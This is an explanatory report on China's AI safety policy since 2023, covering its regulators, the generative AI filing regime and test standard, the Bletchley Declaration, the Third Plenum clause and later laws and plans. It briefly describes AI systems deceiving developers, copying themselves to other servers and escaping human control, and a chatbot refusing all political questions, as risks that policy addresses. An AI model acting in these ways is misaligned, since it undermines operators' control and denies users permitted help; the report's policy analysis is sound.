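# China's policy on catastrophic and frontier AI risks: its commitments since 2023, and how they compare with those of other AI powers

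## Who makes AI policy in China, and what "safety" means there

China has no single law on artificial intelligence (AI) and no single agency in charge of it. The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction, and several ministries and regulators write the rules that companies must follow. Since 2023 these bodies, together with research institutes and industry associations close to them, have also issued a series of documents on the gravest risks from the most capable AI systems. Some of these documents bind companies, but most do not.

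*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical infrastructure. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to attack computer networks or to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring customers, but these measures do little against a system that copies itself to another server without being told to.

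### The Party and the ministries

According to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, the Party holds real political power. Ministries report to Party commissions of senior leaders, and Party committees sit inside state organisations. The leaders approve and steer policy but rarely deal with regulatory detail. The ministries and regulators below them issue almost all of China's AI regulations, while the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans.

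The 2023 rule on generative AI shows how this works. The internet regulator published a strict draft in April. By then the economy was weak, and the leadership had concluded from ChatGPT that Chinese AI was behind. Scholars and companies pressed for changes, the final version in July was softer, and a standards committee then worked out the technical detail. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels vulnerable. They add that this cycle has been harder to read since early 2025, when the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek restored the leaders' confidence but the economy stayed weak.

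The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for the internet, data and AI. It is a Party body as well as a state one, and also serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). These Party ties largely explain what the CAC has looked for in AI models.

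Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT's debut, China's leadership chose the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The role was never announced, and he can't say how well the arrangement works. It is visible in key AI regulations, which the NDRC has signed second, right after the CAC. In China, the order of signatures is a rough measure of influence. *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1* (Tang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson promised systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response.

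Three ministries matter for the later story:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going, and since 2023 it has housed the office of the Party's science and technology commission. It now has little to do with domestic AI rules.
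- The Ministry of State Security is the foreign intelligence service. It takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities.

The legislature, the National People's Congress, passes laws through its Standing Committee for most of the year. Ministries usually write the drafts. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 lists fourteen bills for submission and the bodies drafting each one, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). None is an AI law, although the plan's preface promises to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. An NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November 2026, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI statute. Three days later, the Standing Committee ratified the agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law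 against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Much of the work on severe risks happens lower down. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under the CAC's guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that has tested AI systems since 2018. It also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include companies and universities, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked safety bodies, explains. The same people turn up in several of these places. When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, it took its chair from Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, and one of its vice-chairs from CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and publishes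 the most regular English-language record of Chinese policy on it.)

Asia Society finds that China has no body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the power to act on the results, and that the United States has much the same gap. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not fill this gap. It is a network of existing institutions and tests no models itself, though several of its members do.

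### From Party decision to voluntary pledge

Kwan Yee Ng's 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* arranges Chinese AI policy documents in layers from hard to soft. The layers are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a company that ignores them.

Party decisions carry the most political weight but have no direct legal effect on companies. The Party's Central Committee meets in plenum once or twice a year, and the resulting documents are among the most authoritative signals of what the leadership wants. They are addressed to officials, who are supposed to turn them into rules. A company can legally ignore them, but doing so would be unwise. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, provincial authorities began screening the company's potential investors, and that some of its staff gave up their passports.

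Laws rank second only to the constitution, followed by State Council regulations and then departmental rules, according to China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* Breaking a law can lead to very large fines. During the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains provisions on AI, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

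China regulates AI mainly through departmental rules, which a ministry or regulator can issue on its own authority, within the limits of existing laws and State Council regulations. The main tool in these rules is *filing*, which means a provider cannot legally launch a public generative AI service until it has carried out a security assessment and registered its model with the CAC. The requirement covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

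Rules of this kind can change what companies offer before anyone is fined. In April 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued measures on chatbots with humanlike personas. From 15 July, platforms hosting such chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users had to submit a security assessment. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the feature that let users create such chatbots before the deadline arrived.

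The legal labels are most misleading for standards. Under the Standardization Law, companies must apply mandatory national standards, while the state "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones (Lexis China, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017). On paper, a company can ignore a recommended standard without breaking the law, but a regulator can still use the standard to judge companies. Ng describes this happening in the filing process, where developers had to assess their own models. The assessments largely followed a technical document that TC260 had issued in February 2024, which was then on its way to becoming a recommended national standard. A developer that ignored the document risked its filing, and therefore its right to launch.

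Technical guidance, such as TC260's practice guides and its AI Safety Governance Framework, ranks below the standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) classes the Framework as non-binding. However, TC260 draws on it when choosing which standards to write. Ministries also publish joint "opinions" that announce where regulation is heading. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) covers one on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

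Voluntary pledges are the least binding. A company that breaks one breaks no rule and mainly risks its reputation. That risk still carries some weight. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies submit to CAICT's tests largely because a good score helps sell the product.

Content from soft documents can move into more authoritative ones, which is the main reason to take the soft documents seriously. Ng argues that if the CAC began to worry about biological weapons, it could add questions about them to the existing self-assessment without any new law. But content doesn't always move up. In a February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. Three months later, the committee left those risks out of the first draft of the national standard.

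### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". English speakers in the field tend to use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and runaway systems and "AI security" for keeping out attackers. Some translators write "safety/security", as ChinAI does when it calls a CAICT study the *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

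A third meaning, which causes more trouble, is what the CAC calls "content security": AI must not produce text or images that upset the Party's control of information. The CAC has concentrated on this for most of the past five years, and the national standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, reflects it. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, the standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least monthly, and guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks would be familiar abroad, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

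Colville also asked three approved Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that sample test questions for the standard treat as a threat to national unity. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and added government-sponsored ones. The test was small, but the answers are what one would expect if developers had prepared for that question bank.

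A single benchmark can cover all three meanings of "safety". CAICT's safety benchmark has tested models for violent content, offences against "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights". The last category appears to be an attempt to detect models that have developed goals of their own.

Sheehan thinks the meaning of *anquan* has widened in recent years to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control. Colville is wary of Chinese promises of *anquan*. He points out that ten of the companies that signed the industry's safety pledge of December 2024 also contributed to the content standard, and infers that they probably understand "safety" in the pledge as putting political security first. That inference seems too strong, since regulators would consult the largest AI companies on almost any standard, and a company can work on both censorship and loss of control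 under the same heading without confusing them. His underlying point is stronger. When he wrote in 2025, models had to pass political tests to reach the market, while loss of control appeared mostly in guidance and pledges.

In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC itself had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Readers can tell which of these a text is about from the risks it lists and the tests a company has to pass, but not from the word *anquan* alone.

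### The documents in order

China's 2023 texts on AI are its rules for generative AI and two international statements. In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. Accounts of Chinese AI policy often conflate texts that are more than a year apart.

| Date | Document | Kind | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Departmental rule | Singer and Sheehan |
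| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Diplomatic statement | Singer and Sheehan |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom | International declaration | Singer and Sheehan |
| **July 2024** | **Third Plenum decision** | **Party decision** | Singer and Sheehan |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Technical guidance | Asia Society |
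| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary pledge | China Media Project |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Voluntary framework | Asia Society |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Technical guidance | Asia Society |
| January 2026 | Revised Cybersecurity Law takes effect | Law | Global Times |
| May 2026 | Joint opinions on AI agents | Policy opinions | Trivium China |
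| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Technical guidance | Concordia AI |
| October 2026 | AI export controls | Export rules | Concordia AI |
| November 2026 | Ratification of the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | International agreement | Xinhua |

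## The 2023 commitments: rules for generative AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Three of the texts in that table appeared within four months of each other in 2023. The Interim Measures are a domestic rule backed by penalties, and they still determine which chatbots the Chinese public can legally use. The other two are non-binding international statements that cover severe risks much more extensively.

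### Who has to file

Seven Chinese central government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model.

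Officials have generally required every public-facing chatbot and image generator to file, although the duty formally covers only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this practice based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. By some accounts, officials also applied the duty to a few products intended only for businesses. Foreign companies file too. Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

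Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This leaves a big gap for severe risks, because the duty to file depends on public release, however capable the model is. A laboratory could train the most capable model in China and use it internally for a year without filing anything, even though loss of control could begin inside the laboratory. Developers that only publish a model for download can also avoid filing.

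Applications that call somebody else's filed model through an API take a lighter route called *registration*, which local offices of the CAC handle.

### From the form to the filing number

The Interim Measures contain almost nothing on how filing works, but some local governments have explained it to companies. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* divides the process into six steps:

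1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents from the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company changes them and submits again.
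6. The national CAC repeats the review of the documents and carries out its own technical review. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to start again.

The documents include a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Companies that only need to register can leave out the security assessment report. There are two kinds of test account, with and without the service's extra moderation, so officials can see what the model produces without it.

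It is less clear who runs the tests. Some of Bit Wise's lawyers believed that the CAC had outsourced them to other agencies, which they couldn't name. Sources also disagreed on whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the paperwork. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office in Guangdong does test them. The CAC has not published the questions its testers ask, though all the insiders expected content control to be the main priority.

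### The test standard, and one imaginary chatbot

A company can use *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) for its own assessment. This recommended national standard, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025. It replaced TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and kept the main numbers. The new standard groups 31 risks into five categories.

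| Category | Number of risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy |
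| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The bank must contain at least 2,000, so a developer has some freedom over how to distribute the other 870.

Suppose a Chinese start-up is building a text chatbot. Before collecting training data, it samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check 4,000 of the collected items by hand, and no more than 160 may be bad. Finally, software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

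The start-up also writes its question banks. The main bank holds 2,000 questions designed to draw out the 31 risks. Another holds 500 questions that Lantern should refuse, and a third holds 500 that it should answer. The third bank has to include questions on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so that testers can detect a chatbot that refuses everything political to be safe.

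Staff now draw 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and read Lantern's answers. They find at least one of the 31 risks in 130 answers. The pass rate is therefore 87%, below the 90% that the standard requires, so the start-up retrains the model and tests it again. This time 70 answers fail, and Lantern passes with 93%. It must also reach 90% when software, such as a keyword filter, judges the answers. Finally, Lantern must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from the refusal bank and no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer.

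The provincial office then reviews Lantern, and may send it back to the start-up for more retraining, before the national CAC reviews it. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that, according to Beijing officials in February 2026, the average filing there now took two months. More companies have filed in Beijing than anywhere else. Once Lantern has its filing number, it can open to the public. The start-up must display the number, refresh the question banks every month and the list of at least 10,000 keywords every week, and reassess the model after any important update.

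### What the tests leave out

None of the standard's 31 risks is about biological or chemical weapons, malware, deception of the developer or loss of control. A conscientious developer could classify a question about nerve agents as promoting terrorism or endangering other people's health, but the standard does not require this.

The 2024 requirements did mention such dangers, in the passage on long-term risks that TC260 later dropped. But that passage was in Chapter 4, and companies had to assess themselves only against Chapters 5 to 8, so even before it was dropped they did not have to test for the dangers it named.

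Adding a few questions on weapons to the existing question banks would be a start, but the required pass rates would be far too lenient for them. The rates come from content moderation, where a service handles millions of conversations and some bad answers are bound to get through. A model could meet the 95% refusal rate and still give full instructions for growing a pathogen in reply to one dangerous request in twenty, and an attacker may need only one such answer.

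The standard is even less suited to addressing loss of control. Its tests judge a model's replies to questions, whereas a system that evades its operators would do so through a series of actions, probably with access to tools and networks. The standard also requires developers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor inputs for attacks and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. These security measures mostly protect the model from outsiders and would do little to stop the model from harming people.

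### Is filing a licence?

Bit Wise found two well-known scholars disagreeing about whether companies needed a licence before launch. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote, based on lawyers' observations, that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them.

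The wording of the rules supports Zhang's view. Article 17 refers companies to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which requires them to file within ten working days after starting a service. Article 23 deals separately with "administrative permits" and requires them only where other laws do, which suggests that the drafters did not regard filing as a permit.

The way regulators apply the rules favours Sheehan's view. According to the lawyers, regulators had added a second procedure for generative AI alongside the 2022 one. The older procedure was largely a formality, but in the new one officials got access to the model before launch and could send it back for several rounds of retraining. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies might have to keep doing so for a long time. Concordia AI also concluded that filing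 "resembles a licensing regime". The existence of two procedures may explain part of the disagreement, if Zhang's lawyers meant the easier one.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has approved many generative AI services. It had accepted 302 by the end of 2024, and its local offices had registered another 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. A year later, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services. The CAC's latest count, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. The list counts services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. The CAC doesn't publish how many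 applicants withdrew or are still waiting, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate.

Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, regulators punish violations under existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws are silent, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Platforms also do some of the enforcement. Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked permits under earlier rules, according to a 2023 analysis by the law firm Han Kun. In 2025 the CAC made unfiled models one of the first targets of a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* found that local penalties mostly concerned content or missing filings. The first phase of another campaign, in 2026, dealt with more than 14,000 AI products for various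 violations, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's AI monthly for July 2026.

In practice, filing works as a licence for a new public chatbot, but it is closer to registration for an application built on a filed model. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on its inspections of filed and registered services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. The bureau called filing a procedure for market access and no proof of safety, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reported. It also complained that most operators concentrated on making the model say fewer wrong things and neglected control over its outputs and data flows. The filing test encourages this focus because it uses thousands of questions to check what a model says.

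Bit Wise was more hopeful, arguing that a government that already gets access to models before launch, and can hold them back, could use this power to address frontier risks. It still lacks a test for those risks and a way to cover models that are never released publicly.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. It is a short list of principles for governments and developers everywhere. It calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it always remains under human control, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, with stricter management for higher risks.

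The Initiative does not define the levels of risk, name a body to do the testing, or specify what a developer should do with a model that fails. It also does not define "human control", which could mean anything from a switch that turns a system off to a person approving each of its decisions.

Article 3 of the Interim Measures had already committed regulators to grading by risk three months earlier, saying that generative AI would be managed by category and grade. The filing process makes little use of this principle, applying the same question banks and pass rates to a small company's homework helper and to the strongest general-purpose model in the country. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and might reserve the thorough procedure for a smaller number of high-risk models. The 2025 national standard calls for extra protection in sensitive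 settings such as medicine and critical infrastructure, but it has no category for models with dangerous capabilities.

The Initiative asks countries to work together against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and urges major powers to be prudent about military AI. Much of the rest is about who gets to develop the technology. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before China announced the Initiative. The Initiative also supports discussions at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI, a theme of China's later diplomacy.

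The Global AI Governance Initiative's lines on human control matter beyond its complaint about chips. Because Xi launched the Initiative himself, officials and researchers in China can cite it when they propose work on these risks. But it did not immediately require companies to change anything.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks later, on 1 November, China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The British government had called the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park specifically to discuss frontier AI. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China.

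The Declaration is far more specific about danger than the Initiative. It identifies particular risks at the "frontier", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. It distinguishes intentional misuse from unintended control problems, where a system does not follow human intent, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It warns that the most significant capabilities of these models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

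By signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, China recognized the risks of both misuse and loss of control. It also accepted that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on those risks.

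The same text allows national approaches to differ according to circumstances and legal frameworks, and it includes no deadlines, inspections or penalties. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments went further and agreed with leading AI companies on a role for governments in testing models before and after release. Neither China nor its companies were part of that group.

The Declaration obliged China to do little at home, as the filing test shows. The test's standard, which took effect two years after Bletchley, covers neither weapons nor loss of control. This may be partly because Chinese ministries divide the work. The Ministry of Science and Technology went to Bletchley and had co-signed the Interim Measures, but the CAC runs filing.

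### What was binding

| Text | Whom it addresses | If they ignore it | What it contains on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, July 2023 | Providers of public generative AI services in mainland China | Warnings, suspension, penalties under other laws | Nothing specific |
| National standard for filing, in force since November 2025 | The same providers | No direct penalty, but the filing may stall | Nothing specific |
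| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Governments and developers everywhere | No legal consequence | Human control, testing by level of risk, misuse by terrorists |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The governments that endorsed it, and frontier developers | No legal consequence | Catastrophic harm, misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, problems of control |

At the end of 2023, a Chinese regulator could suspend a chatbot for what it said about separatism, but no Chinese rule required the developer to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

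## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 and the laws and plans that followed

The Party's Central Committee put AI safety on its list of reforms in July 2024, eight months after the Bletchley summit. Its Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July, adopted a decision of about 50 pages with some 300 reform measures. Third plenums usually deal with the economy, and the one in 1978 began "Reform and Opening Up". AI was a minor subject in the 2024 decision. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* found four mentions of it, only one of which concerns safety.

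### Twelve characters

The AI safety clause in the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) is half a sentence long. In the official English version, the Party promises to strengthen cybersecurity and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The twelve-character Chinese original (建立人工智能安全监管制度) doesn't name a regulator, a law or a single risk, and the word *anquan* can mean safety, security or both.

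The clause comes at the end of item 51, in the decision's part on national security. The item's English title refers to "public security", but most of it covers what English speakers would call public safety: disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and early warning of biological dangers. Cybersecurity and AI come last. The item before it covers the national security system as a whole, and the one after covers neighbourhood governance and crime.

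The decision covers generative AI separately, in item 40, which is in the part on culture. There the Party promises to improve how it develops and manages the technology. This promise comes between a sentence on managing the media and online public opinion and one on governing the internet by law and protecting minors. The drafters therefore grouped generative AI with the media, whereas they placed AI safety alongside natural disasters and food safety.

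The Party also used different verbs in the two passages, saying it would "improve" (完善) the management of generative AI but "establish" (建立) oversight of AI safety. Companies had been filing their chatbots with the CAC for almost a year when the plenum met, so there was already a system to improve. "Establish" suggests that the leaders did not regard filing as the safety oversight they wanted. The verbs are weak evidence, since both are common in Party documents, but this reading fits the position of the two passages.

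The decision gives officials until 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, to complete its reforms. It promises some laws by name, including one on the private sector and an environmental code, but not an AI law.

### The official explanation

Two Party publishing houses compiled a study guide to the decision for officials. One belongs to the Propaganda Department and the other to the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Interpret: China, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has published a partial English translation, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Question 97 is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, and the guide gives three reasons.

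The first reason is the speed of the technology. The guide says AI could change employment, strain laws and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, so the state should act before the harm occurs. The second reason is economic. The guide says China should avoid the old mistake of "development first, governance later", give up growth that comes at the expense of safety, and check each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots. The third reason is diplomatic. The guide mentions American safety standards, European regulation and the British summit, and urges China to help lead global governance and oppose exclusive technology clubs.

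The answer does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The guide repeats Xi's demand that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but it doesn't define "controllable", just as the Global AI Governance Initiative didn't define "human control".

The advice about disruptive innovations is more relevant to severe risks than the guide's list of risks is. Taken literally, it would mean testing each new generation of models for dangers that older models did not pose. The filing test does not do this, because it checks every model against the same 31 risks.

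In the translation, the heading of Question 97 has "AI safety" and the text below it has "AI security", for the same Chinese phrase.

### Severe risks, national security or censorship?

Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan calling the clause the "clearest indication" so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top of the Party and that the leadership intended to act. The neighbouring subjects support his reading, since biosecurity and major emergencies are fields in which governments prepare for rare but very large harms. If the leadership had only wanted to clean up chatbot output, it could have stopped at item 40. The study guide's reference to the British summit, which was about frontier AI, gives his reading a little more support. But neither the decision nor the guide names a catastrophic risk.

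Writing for the China Media Project in September 2024, Alex Colville connected the safety clause with the line on generative AI and presented the planned oversight system as part of the effort to manage that technology. This reading has some support, because TC260, which produced the first follow-up to the plenum, the AI Safety Governance Framework, had already written instructions for removing sensitive political material from training data. Colville found that the framework's concerns included "ideological security" and the possibility that AI might compete with humans for control.

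The decision's text is harder to reconcile with the view that AI safety here means content control. It places AI safety and online content eleven items apart, and the study guide's answer on AI safety does not mention online content or ideology.

The clause can also be read, correctly, as a national security measure. It appears in the national security part of the decision, and the guide places AI within Xi's "Overall National Security Outlook", a doctrine that extends national security far beyond defence. Question 95 of the guide lists sixteen fields the doctrine covers, including culture, biology, the deep sea and the polar regions. AI is not on that list, although Question 97 calls it an important part of the doctrine. Because the doctrine is broad enough to cover both censorship and biosecurity, this reading does not show whether Sheehan or Colville is right.

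On balance, the text supports Sheehan's reading, but only in part. The leaders seem to have wanted something new, and they put it next to the state's other systems for preventing accidents and disasters. It is impossible to tell from twelve characters whether they had engineered pathogens or runaway AI systems in mind. The later texts are better evidence of what officials took the mandate to cover.

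### Xi's remarks and the Five-Year Plan

In April 2025 Xi set out his priorities for AI at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people. One contributor to a *Forum* on the session, published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, emphasised how much of the message was about using AI throughout the economy. On this view, China believes it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. On governance, the session called for AI to be "beneficial, safe, and fair".

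Xi also called for safety monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, which was more specific than the plenum clause. These are terms from disaster management, which fits that clause's place beside disaster relief. They cover watching for problems and responding to them, but do not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a dangerous model.

Eleven months later, the same functions appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the wording closely follows Xi's remarks. The previous plan contained one brief reference to innovation in AI safety technology. The new one mentions AI 30 times and deals with its safety in several sections. It calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and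 ethics guidelines, and risk management over the "full AI lifecycle".

A model's lifecycle includes its training and its use inside the company, so lifecycle risk management could cover the laboratories that filing does not. Regulators would first have to give this approach legal force, and the plan leaves the details to them.

The only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. AI Safety in China considers general language sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is reasonable, but the drafters were specific about technology, naming AI agents, multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text) and swarm intelligence. They could also have briefly named misuse for biological weapons or loss of control.

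People at the same annual meetings in March 2026 were discussing loss of control over AI, so ignorance does not explain the omission. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the state's political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities and broad permissions could escape human control. The industry minister told reporters that AI must remain under people's control. The NDRC's annual report promised faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks.

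The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AI Safety in China notes that no major national policy document had used the term since a brief mention in 2023. It cautions that the Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean "general artificial intelligence" and does not always imply the ambitions associated with "AGI" in English. "Exploring pathways" also falls short of a crash programme. Still, a government that wants to explore such systems has more reason to explain how it would keep them under control.

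Some of the plan's language on AI and security concerns the state's use of AI to keep order rather than the safety of AI itself. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a passage from the draft about deepening the use of AI in "security governance", including early warning and command.

Officials take Five-Year Plans very seriously because the plans guide budgets, careers and the work of regulators, but a company cannot violate a plan as it can a law.

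### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature had meanwhile put AI safety into a statute. On 28 October 2025 it revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since the law took effect in 2017, and added a new Article 20 on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the article commits the state to three kinds of work:

- It will support AI research and development, and the supply of data and computing power.
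- It will improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight.
- It will promote new ways of managing cybersecurity, including with AI.

In each case the article requires the state to act. It belongs to the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes in general terms what the government will do. The article does not require developers to test a model, report a dangerous capability or delay a release. It also leaves out the use of AI for cyberattacks, which is surprising in a cybersecurity law.

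The clause still gives regulators a national law to cite when they write rules on AI risk assessment. Before, they could cite only a Party decision and some general powers. But until they write such rules, Article 20 contains no requirement that a developer could violate.

### Ethics review before a project starts

The ethics review measures that MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026 do create duties for developers. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they proceed. The August 2025 draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", a qualification that the final version dropped.

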